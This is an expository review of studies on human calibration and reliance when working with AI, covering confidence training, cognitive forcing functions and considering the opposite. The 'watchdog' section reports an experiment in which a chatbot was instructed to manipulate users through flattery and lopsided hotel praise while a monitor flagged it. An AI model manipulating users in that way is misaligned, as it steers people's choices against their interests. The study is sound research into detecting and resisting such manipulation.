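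Neither kind of feedback shows people what to change. Someone who says 80% and turns out to be wrong may have been overconfident, or this may be one of the 20% of cases she should expect to get wrong. A Brier score doesn't show the direction of the error either. Ann, who was ten points overconfident, and Ben, who was ten points underconfident after the cut, both scored 0.17. From that score alone, neither can tell whether to raise or lower their confidence.

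A calibration curve shows whether people are overconfident or underconfident. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback on people's own performance with feedback about the task environment, and found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. Many other programmes, including one that Stone and colleagues studied in 2023, combine expert instruction with personal feedback, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible for any improvement.

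Even good feedback may not improve resolution. Caplin and colleagues cite a study of feedback on perceptual judgments by Haddara and Rahnev (2022), subtitled "Reduction in bias but no change in sensitivity". Training of this kind can make Ann as well calibrated as Ben, but it probably can't give either of them Carla's resolution.

Training is also slower when nobody knows the answers yet. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied people predicting world events. A forecaster who needs 100 results has to wait for 100 events, and by then she may have changed how she works. Quiz questions give results much faster, but their usefulness depends on the kind of transfer that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found unreliable.

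Training against other biases may transfer better. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) found that the benefit of debiasing training carried over to a later business case, but they measured people's decisions, not their calibration.

### Three experiments on guessing incomes

Ma and colleagues carried out the most direct tests of whether calibrating people's self-confidence helps them work with an AI. In their first experiment, 94 people guessed strangers' incomes with an AI that was right in 15 of 20 cases, and nobody was trained. A first answer counted as mismatched if the person was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. When people disagreed with the AI, mismatched first answers led to more wrong final answers. People apparently keep answers they feel sure of and give up the others, so correcting their confidence ought to improve their choices.

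The second experiment compared ways of correcting it. There was no AI, and 241 people judged 20 strangers under one of four conditions:

- The 57 people in the "think the opposite" group named features of each stranger that pointed to the other answer. They also gave the likeliest reason for being wrong, and only then stated their confidence.
- The 67 people in the betting group could stake up to 10 coins on each answer before stating their confidence. They had 200 coins, worth a dollar in total.
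- The 55 people in the feedback group first judged 20 extra strangers. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. At the end they saw their calibration curve beside an ideal one. They had no feedback during the main task.
- The 62 people in the control group just answered and stated their confidence.

Thinking of the opposite and feedback both lowered ECE compared with the control group, but betting did not. People who had to think of the opposite found the task more complex and mentally demanding than the other groups. Feedback's only drawback was the extra time it took.

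Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed because the coins were worth too little. The betting rule itself may be a better explanation. A person who stakes b coins on an answer with probability p of being right can expect to win

b × p − b × (1 − p) = b(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, so her best stake is 10 coins whether she is 55% or 95% sure. Under the Brier score, by contrast, she does best by stating exactly how sure she is.

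The success of the feedback is harder to explain. The curve divided 20 answers into five bins, and about four answers per bin is far too few to be reliable. But people also saw the right answers to 20 practice questions, which could have taught them something about incomes. The feedback group was more accurate than the control group in the main task, and higher accuracy can lower ECE even when confidence doesn't change. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the improvement, because the betting group also became more accurate and its ECE did not improve measurably. Still, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from people learning about their own confidence.

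In the third experiment, with an AI that displayed its confidence, 57 of the 117 participants had the feedback session first. The session lowered the ECE of their self-confidence and reduced their underreliance, but not their overreliance. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever of the two was more confident, which is sensible if both are well calibrated. Their final answers were also more accurate than the other group's.

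The fall in underreliance is weaker evidence than it looks. People in the feedback group got 78% right before they saw the AI's suggestions, which was already better than the AI's 75%. People who start with more right answers will score lower on underreliance as Ma and colleagues define it, even if they handle advice no better than before. Ma and colleagues also measured accuracy in just the cases where people had disagreed with the AI, which depends less on how good their first answers were. The groups did not differ significantly on that measure, and the feedback group's accuracy did not rise significantly after they saw the AI's suggestions. Most of the session's benefit seems to have come before people saw those suggestions.

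Following the more confident party also leads to some errors. When the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, people who had received feedback made more errors than people who had not. A well-calibrated AI will produce many such cases. In the first experiment, the AI had high confidence in 10 cases and got 9 of them right, and low confidence in the other 10 and got 6 right. Its confidence was therefore misleading in 7 of the 20 cases. Following the AI's confidence still helps on average, but calibrated self-confidence does not enable a person to identify those seven cases.

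### A tutorial about one's own skill

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tried to correct people's view of their overall skill rather than their confidence in each answer. Its 249 participants worked through two batches of six logic problems with an AI that was right on four problems in each batch. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right, which makes this one of the few studies in which people judged work they had done with an AI's advice.

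In the first batch, people who overestimated their score agreed with the AI 59% of the time, while those who estimated it accurately agreed 69% of the time. The overestimators also got fewer problems right (45% against 61%). Some of this difference in accuracy is automatic, since a person who does badly on a batch is more likely to have overestimated their score.

Between the batches, half of the participants worked through a four-problem tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. Of those who took it, 87 had misjudged their score in the first batch. Their average error in estimating their score fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14, and it fell for both those who had overestimated and those who had underestimated.

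The effect on their use of the AI was mixed. The 50 overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which could be chance, and they handled disagreements with the AI somewhat better. The 37 underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have given them the illusion that they were better than the AI.

Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. With only six problems, many people who underestimate their score have had a lucky batch, and many who overestimate it have had an unlucky one. Both groups would tend to move toward the average on the next six problems even without the tutorial, and both did move toward the 57% average over the two batches. The underestimators also agreed with the AI about as often after the tutorial as before (70% against 68%), which doesn't suggest that they had started to think less of it. The same problem affects the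 improvement in self-assessment, because He and colleagues selected people whose first estimates were wrong. When He and colleagues compared second-batch results for people with and without the tutorial, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The harm to underestimators and the benefit to overestimators are probably both much smaller than they look.

### Do calibrated people gain more from AI?

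Caplin and colleagues tested whether people who were already well calibrated benefited more from an AI, without training anyone. They showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An AI's estimate accompanied half the photographs for 493 participants, while the other 239 never saw one. They measured each person's accuracy and calibration on photographs without AI estimates and the benefit of the AI on the rest, so that chance results on one set could not distort both measurements.

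The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average. Among people who were equally accurate without it, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained another 1.4 points. People with low accuracy and good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points. Caplin and colleagues found that less confident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was wrong, and more confident people did relatively worse where it was right. Nearly 80% of people were overconfident when working alone, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across the whole group.

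Caplin and colleagues then used their statistical model to estimate what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. Without AI, the middle half of participants spanned 5.8 points of accuracy. The AI narrowed this to 3.9 points, and perfect calibration would narrow it to 2.3, because the least accurate people also tended to be the worst calibrated. This estimate assumes that people who became well calibrated through training would use the AI like people who already were, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work. Caplin and colleagues leave open whether training can improve calibration for work with AI, and whom it would help.

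*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) looked for the same pattern in data from 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Martin also worked on the photograph study. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more accuracy from AI than equally accurate colleagues did. This difference is small, but it is about as large as the AI's average benefit, which was an increase in accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%.

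The radiology result depends on how calibration is measured. Martin mainly used the absolute difference between average confidence and average accuracy. With ECE instead, the estimated benefit fell to 0.36 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both studies measured how accurate people were with the AI, but neither tested whether the better-calibrated people stayed calibrated while using it.

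### AI-literacy training is something else

Employers are more likely to offer a course on AI than a calibration session. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

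Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained errors, the loss in those cases would be about 28 points. Twenty hours of training, including practice in criticising AI output, did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice.

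The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the other group's benefit from good advice. It measured the quality of diagnoses but not physicians' confidence, so it gives no direct evidence about calibration.

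A physician can learn from an AI-literacy course that chatbots invent facts, but she needs calibration training that uses her own results to learn that she is right only 70% of the time when she says she is 90% sure.

### What to practise on

Someone preparing to work with an AI could practise by answering questions with it and rating her confidence in each final answer. The trainer would then draw one calibration curve for her unaided answers and another for her assisted answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results on difficulty suggest that both are necessary, since confidence that suits one level of accuracy may be wrong for another. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of training. The tutorial by He and colleagues comes closest, but it had only four problems, far too few for a calibration curve.

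There is also a theoretical reason to practise with the AI itself. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) asked when a person with coherent beliefs should expect to be well calibrated. She should always expect it if she learns the outcome of each event before judging the next. Without that feedback, she should expect it for a set of events she regards as interchangeable only if she also regards them as independent. They concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

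Answers from one AI are not independent events. Suppose a user thinks that an AI is equally likely to be 95% or 65% accurate on her kind of question. The reasonable confidence to give each answer is then 80%. But over 100 answers she will turn out to be about 15 points underconfident or overconfident, even though her reasoning was sound. No amount of practice with almanac questions would have prevented this. She could almost certainly find out which accuracy the AI has by checking 50 of its answers, since she would expect about 47 right in one case and about 32 in the other.

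## Making people think before they accept the AI's answer

Calibration training takes place before the work begins, so people have to remember what they learned when an AI's answer appears. Cognitive forcing functions instead make people think at the moment of decision. Researchers have mostly tested how these functions affect overreliance, and have very rarely checked how they affect people's confidence.

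The idea comes from medicine. Many wrong diagnoses happen because doctors who know enough to get the case right settle too early on a familiar pattern. In 2003 the physician Pat Croskerry proposed "cognitive forcing strategies" to prevent this. A hospital might require a checklist, a pause before the final diagnosis, or a statement that the doctor has ruled out some alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite evidence that building such steps into the decision improves diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases in general, and they adapt the idea for people who work with an AI.

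### Four ways to interrupt someone

The most common method is to make people answer first. Someone who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own tends to start from it and look for reasons it fits, which psychologists call anchoring. If she has already written down her own diagnosis, she can compare it with the AI's and may want to know why they differ.

The second method is a delay. Buçinca and colleagues showed people a message for 30 seconds telling them that the AI was processing an image. They hoped that people would form a guess while they waited and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. But the delay doesn't require people to do this, and a bored user can do something else until it ends.

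Designers can also hide the AI's answer until the person asks for it. People sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, so they may give advice they requested a fairer hearing. They may also read the explanation more carefully because they chose to see it. But some people never ask. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) studied people prescribing exercise with an AI's help. Those low in need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, were unlikely to request advice, while those high in it were more than twice as keen to see it.

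The last method is a partial explanation, in which the AI gives its answer but only part of its reasoning. The user has to work out the rest to check the answer. For example, an AI that recommends a route might show only the first few steps.

Answering first could improve people's confidence judgments even if it never changed an answer, because it gives them two opinions to compare. Take someone who is right 64% of the time on yes-or-no questions and has an AI that is right 80% of the time. Suppose that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

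Chance of agreeing = 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.584

Chance that an agreed answer is right = 0.512 / 0.584 ≈ 0.88

When they disagree, the AI is right about 69% of the time (0.288 / 0.416). If she sees only the AI's answer and always accepts it, the best she can do is report 80% confidence every time. If she answers first and still always accepts the AI's answer, she can report 88% when they agree and 69% when they don't. She is no more accurate than before and still perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is now higher when the answer is more likely to be right, which lowers her Brier score from 0.160 to about 0.152. The gain shrinks if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

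The effort of answering first might also make her more confident without making her more accurate, as it did for Eve in the earlier invented example. We can't calculate which effect is larger.

### A checklist for doctors without an AI

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a forcing function based on the mnemonic SLOW on doctors and medical students working alone. S stands for "Sure?", L for what is lacking and what links the findings, O for the opposite, and W for the worst-case scenario. Participants solved ten written cases online, most of them designed to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half of the participants had to complete a checklist of the SLOW prompts before continuing.

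The group with the checklist solved 2.8 cases on average, and the group without it solved 3.1. O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted 168 participants and recruited 300, but most quit after a case or two or entered careless answers, which left 76. A trial that small can miss a modest benefit, but the result still counts against the rise of ten percentage points, or one more case in ten, that they had hoped for. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer cases solved to 0.45 more.

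Participants may never have done the extra thinking. The SLOW group took about 8% longer over the whole set of cases, which could be due to chance, and an on-screen timer pressured everyone to hurry. The checklist also came after each case, when many participants had probably made up their minds. In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students talked through the cases aloud. They rarely changed an answer once they had given it, though they did so slightly more often when they used SLOW.

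O'Sullivan and Schofield did not record how confident people were in their diagnoses. One of the ten cases targeted overconfidence, but it measured only accuracy. In the SLOW group, 24% solved it, compared with 38% of the others, a difference that could again be due to chance. The interviews give some cause for concern, because doctors liked the tool and felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. A checklist that makes people feel more accurate without making them so could leave them more overconfident.

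Other attempts to make professionals pause have had mixed results. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a 2025 review, covered nine studies that encouraged people to stop, reflect or follow a corrective routine before judging someone, for instance in hiring or criminal justice. The interventions were effective in three of the nine studies.

### The meal experiment

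Buçinca and colleagues' founding study of forcing functions with AI used a task that needs no expertise. Participants saw photographs of meals and, for each one, had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so random guessing would identify the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

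A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which contained few anyway. Anyone who looked carefully at the photograph therefore had a chance of noticing the mistake.

The results came from 199 people, each of whom worked with two different designs. In one, there was no AI. Two others showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The remaining three were forcing functions: answering first and then having the chance to revise, waiting 30 seconds, and clicking a button to see the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so they compared them as a group with the two simple designs:

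| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing people to think first reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion. This recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, since people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals. On the stricter test, which required both choices to be right, forcing also improved people's performance when the AI was wrong, but it did not significantly reduce their agreement with the wrong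 suggestions.

Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals, so the averages in the table imply that when it was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its explanation appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing seems to have raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but people must have lost some accuracy there, because the large gain on the AI's mistakes barely changed overall accuracy.

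#### What it cost the users

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least, but the average ratings differed only slightly. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less willing to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. Forcing did not make the task feel harder.

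The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from correlations. People who trusted and liked the design they used more did worse when the AI was wrong. This pattern could easily occur without forcing, because people who trust an AI tend to follow its mistakes.

#### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues split participants in half by their answers to four questions about need for cognition. Among people high in it, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among people low in it, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Forcing also helped the high group, but not the low group, get both choices right significantly more often when the AI was wrong.

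The results support a weaker conclusion than the usual summary, which is that forcing helps people who already like to think. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient by 21 percentage points among those who like to think more and 17 points among those who like to think less, and both increases were significant. A result that is significant in only one half of the sample doesn't establish that the effect differs between the halves, particularly when each contains only about a hundred people.

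With the simple designs, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's mistakes more often than people who don't (77% against 50%). The second group was less accurate in general and made many more mistakes of its own, so its lower overreliance probably doesn't mean it was more critical of the AI. People who enjoy thinking had more to lose by following bad advice, but they also rated the system lower when the design made them think first. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other group's ratings did not change measurably.

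Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance and the same total accuracy, a result that resembles Eve's. They did not record how confident people were in their answers, so calibration could have worsened without anyone noticing.

### Later tests

De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI gave everyone a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in need for cognition again benefited more. The main outcomes were reliance and performance, not calibration.

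These results count against leaving out part of the explanation, at least in tasks where the full explanation is easy to check. A person can add up the lengths along a displayed path faster than she can find the shortest path herself. Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the same conclusion. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that written turn-by-turn directions, which are tedious to follow, did not reduce overreliance however hard the maze was. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that is quick to check may therefore help more than a step that makes people work harder.

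In an experiment on mental health emergencies, none of three forcing methods reduced the bias that an AI introduced into people's decisions, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with recommendations from a biased AI. Vejandla and colleagues published the experiment in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. This account relies on a summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*, which gives no result for participants' confidence.

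#### A watchdog in a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in long conversations rather than on single answers. Their 150 participants planned a week in Paris and then researched a presentation on social media, both with a chatbot instructed to manipulate them on 10 of its 28 turns. On one turn it flattered them. On another it praised a hotel at length and gave only a flat sentence to a nearby hotel that was cheaper and better rated. Each manipulative turn led to a choice, and the researchers counted how often participants chose what the chatbot favoured.

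For some participants, a second program, shown as an animated dog, monitored the conversation for manipulation. When it detected any, the dog barked and the screen showed the suspected kind of manipulation and a question about the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two more groups read a briefing on manipulation before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

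| Condition (30 people each) | Choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the group that could dismiss the warning differed significantly from the group with no protection, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the reply did harm. But a rough 95% interval for the difference between the two warnings, calculated from the reported averages and spread of scores, runs from 1 point in favour of the reply to 20 points against it, so a large extra benefit from the reply is unlikely.

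Both groups saw the same kind of question, so the comparison tests only whether requiring a reply helps. People who could dismiss the question may well have thought about it anyway.

Following the chatbot was also not always a mistake, since a chatbot that flatters its user can still recommend a good museum. The hotel choice is easier to judge because one hotel was more expensive and had worse ratings. Half of the people without protection picked that hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning.

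Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured people's trust in AI, but not their confidence in their choices. They asked participants to flag manipulative messages, and 80% of participants never flagged one. The dismissible warning changed what people chose but didn't measurably improve their ability to identify the manipulation. This is a bad sign for resolution, because people who don't notice the chatbot steering them have no reason to be less confident in the choices where it succeeded.

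### Why forcing helps in some tasks and not in others

Forcing people to think can only help if thinking harder would reveal the AI's mistake. In the meal experiment, the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph, and people without an AI found it about half the time. A biased recommendation in a mental health emergency may look reasonable in any single case. The bias appears only when someone compares many cases, and pausing before each decision doesn't help people do that.

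An earlier experiment on similar decisions suggests leaving out the AI's recommendation instead. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without an AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged features of the case, people's decisions remained unbiased. Leaving out the recommendation was enough because their own judgment was sound. This experiment also measured only decisions and did not test calibration.

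Timing probably matters too. The methods in the meal experiment made people wait, ask or answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. The SLOW checklist and the watchdog's compulsory reply made people question something they had already read or decided. A participant in *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared interface designs for high-stakes decisions, explained why a late feedback step had made little difference: "I had already made my mind up by the third phase". No experiment described here compared the same forcing step before and after the advice, so this is only a plausible explanation.

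Interruptions also add up. The watchdog's detector raised an alarm on about 13 of the 28 turns, so people in the compulsory group had to write about 13 replies in a study that took 30 to 40 minutes. Roughly 4 of those alarms were probably false, since they came on turns when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate. Any short reply let people continue, and they probably put less thought into the last replies than the first. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to language models, cites findings that forcing functions can make automation bias worse and that physicians suffer from "alert fatigue". Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may compete for the attention people need to examine the message, though they did not measure attention or effort.

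Very few researchers directly measure how much people think before accepting an AI's answer. They usually infer it from whether people resist a wrong answer, so when a method fails, it's hard to tell whether it didn't get people to think or the thinking didn't help. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger point out that there is no simple way to assess how much people think, and propose developing a questionnaire.

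#### How good the AI is

Even when forcing works as its designers intended, it can make people less accurate if the AI is good enough. Suppose that forcing always adds 19 points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and takes away 5 when it is right, as it roughly did in the meal experiment. If the AI is right on a share q of the questions, then:

Change in accuracy = 19 × (1 − q) − 5 × q

With the meal experiment's AI (q = 0.75), people gain one point. They break even when q is 19/24, or about 0.79, and lose about 2.6 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The threshold will differ between tasks and will rise as people get better at spotting mistakes. But if an AI is nearly always right, an employer who requires staff to answer every question first could easily reduce accuracy as well as overreliance.

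Interrupting people only when the AI is likely to be wrong would be better. For example, if the meal experiment's figures held for the AI in Ma and colleagues' first income experiment, people forced to think first would lose 2.6 points where the AI was confident (and 90% right) but gain 4.6 where it was not (and 60% right).

Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version of this idea. They used the decisions of 142 people to train a program that chose among four kinds of help for each question, based on how certain the AI was, how much the person seemed to know and the person's need for cognition. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who received help chosen to maximise accuracy were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. The results support adapting the help to the case and the person, but they don't show how much of the gain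 came from making people think before they accepted the AI's answer. The researchers measured accuracy and learning, but not calibration.

### What happens to confidence

Very few studies of cognitive forcing with AI seem to report ECE, Brier scores or overconfidence. Some researchers have measured calibration in experiments where everyone answered first, so they could not tell whether answering first affected it. Ma and colleagues, for example, calculated the ECE of people's self-confidence in such an experiment. In Li and colleagues' experiment, answering first did not stop the AI from shifting people's confidence in their own answers.

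*Harder Than You Think* comes closest to a direct test. It found that people were better calibrated when outside help was delayed or optional, much as help was in two of the meal experiment's forcing designs. This is a good reason to expect some benefit with an AI. But a chatbot usually gives a complete and persuasive argument rather than a simple hint, so the delay has to leave people with some doubt even after they read the argument.

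Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to see the AI's answer immediately or to answer first, asking both groups for the probability that their final answer is right, and comparing the groups' ECE and resolution. If people used agreement with the AI as the arithmetic above suggests, those who answered first would be more confident after agreeing and less confident after disagreeing, and their confidence would better separate right answers from wrong ones. If effort simply made them surer, their confidence would rise whether they agreed or disagreed. The group that answers first should also give an answer and a confidence level on a few questions without any AI. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether forcing had changed people's self-confidence as well as their joint confidence.

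There is little evidence on what people retain once they no longer have the AI's help. In the 2026 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, participants answered some later questions without help. One version of the program chose help to improve people's own skills. It taught them significantly more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition.

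A plain warning about AI errors may carry over better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified tissue samples 60 times with an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 times alone. Those who received a warning took on less of the AI's bias. Like the dismissible alert in the watchdog experiment, the warning required no extra work. Neither experiment tested calibration, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts overcorrected, which is a reason to doubt that a general warning would improve calibration.

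## Considering the opposite of a proposed answer

Most cognitive forcing functions make people stop and think without telling them what to think about. Considering the opposite is more specific. The person takes three steps:

1. She writes down the proposed answer, whether it is her own or the AI's.
2. She lists the best reasons why it could be wrong.
3. She decides how likely it is to be right and writes down that probability.

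The order matters, because reasons that come after the probability can't affect it.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, traced overconfidence to the way people search their memories. One of their quiz questions was whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Someone who vaguely remembers a painting of Romans carrying off Sabine women will lean toward Rome, then look mostly for memories that fit that answer. When she judges her confidence, she finds little evidence against Rome because she has hardly looked for any. Rome is correct, but she would search the same way if her answer were wrong.

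### What listing reasons does to calibration

In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten two-choice questions in the ordinary way. For ten more, they had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each option before choosing, which took about three minutes per question. Participants' accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9% and their average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, so their overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Their Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Calibration improved about as much as it did after Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training sessions, but without any feedback.

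More than half of the fall in overconfidence came from a rise in accuracy that could be due to chance, but the fall in confidence was statistically significant. Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so practice might also have helped, but a second experiment found no improvement over three successive sets of ordinary questions.

That experiment had 200 participants and a quicker procedure. People chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. Each person also answered a set of questions without giving reasons, for comparison. Koriat and colleagues report these results for the two experiments:

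| What people wrote | Overconfidence in points, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both options | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made no difference, presumably because people think of them anyway. Of the three shorter exercises, only writing a single contrary reason improved calibration significantly. Koriat and colleagues were puzzled that writing one reason of each kind did not. But calibration error fell by 0.006 both in that group and in the group that wrote only a contrary reason, so the table gives little evidence that adding a supporting reason weakens the effect. Better evidence comes from a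 later group of 44 people who wrote one reason for each option before choosing, and whose calibration did not improve at all.

Finding a contrary reason was hard. Of the 66 people asked for one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 people out of the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant when they were included.

The technique may do less for resolution. In the first experiment, people rated how strong each of their reasons was. Their confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for it (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons for the other option. Listing contrary reasons seems to have lowered people's confidence in general, like the ten-point cut in the earlier example of Ann and Ben, without lowering it most where the contrary case was strongest. Resolution improved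 from 0.009 to 0.018, but not significantly. People who use the technique should therefore lower their confidence more for a strong objection than for a weak one.

### Why an instruction to be fair does less

An earlier experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper showed how biased people can be when they judge evidence. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Telling people to be objective would be an easier remedy than having them consider the opposite.

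Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two remedies for this sort of bias in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One experiment concerned new evidence on social issues, and the other concerned the way people test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite corrected people's judgments more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible did, whether the experimenters told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. People who already think they are being fair probably don't know what else to do when told to be fair. Both experiments tested for bias rather than calibration.

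Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one knew it would happen, has produced similar results. Koriat and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Fischhoff in which neither warning people about the bias nor urging them to work harder reduced it. Explaining how a different outcome could have happened reduced it greatly. Roese and Vohs (2012) also conclude in their review that considering alternative causes can reduce hindsight bias.

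Prompting people to consider the opposite may not be enough on its own. The SLOW checklist for doctors included this as one of its four prompts, and the checklist did not improve their diagnoses.

### Any plausible alternative may do

Many answers have no single opposite. If an AI names one of seven diseases that fit the symptoms, the user could consider any of the other six. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested whether it matters which alternative people consider.

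In one of their experiments, 115 baseball fans read scouting reports on the seven teams in a division. Most then imagined that the Montreal Expos had won it and explained how that could have happened. Some of these people went on to explain a win by another team. Everyone then estimated Montreal's real chance of winning:

| Explanations written | Chance given to Montreal |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
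| Montreal only | 69% |
| Montreal, then St. Louis | 45% |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51% |
| Montreal, then a team of the person's choice | 45% |
| Montreal, then Florida | 64% |

Fans who explained why Montreal might win came to think a Montreal win much more likely. Also explaining a win by any reasonable rival removed this effect, but explaining a win by Florida, a new team that nobody expected to do well, did not. An AI that gives one answer with a tidy explanation may similarly make that answer seem more likely to its user, although the fans wrote their explanations themselves.

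This experiment measured how likely people thought one outcome was, which can't show whether they were calibrated. Even the group that explained nothing probably gave Montreal too high a chance, at 46%. On average, that group expected Philadelphia to finish slightly ahead of Montreal. If it also gave Philadelphia at least a 46% chance, the other five teams would have had no more than 8% between them. Considering a rival only brought people back to the confidence they would have had anyway, which was probably too high.

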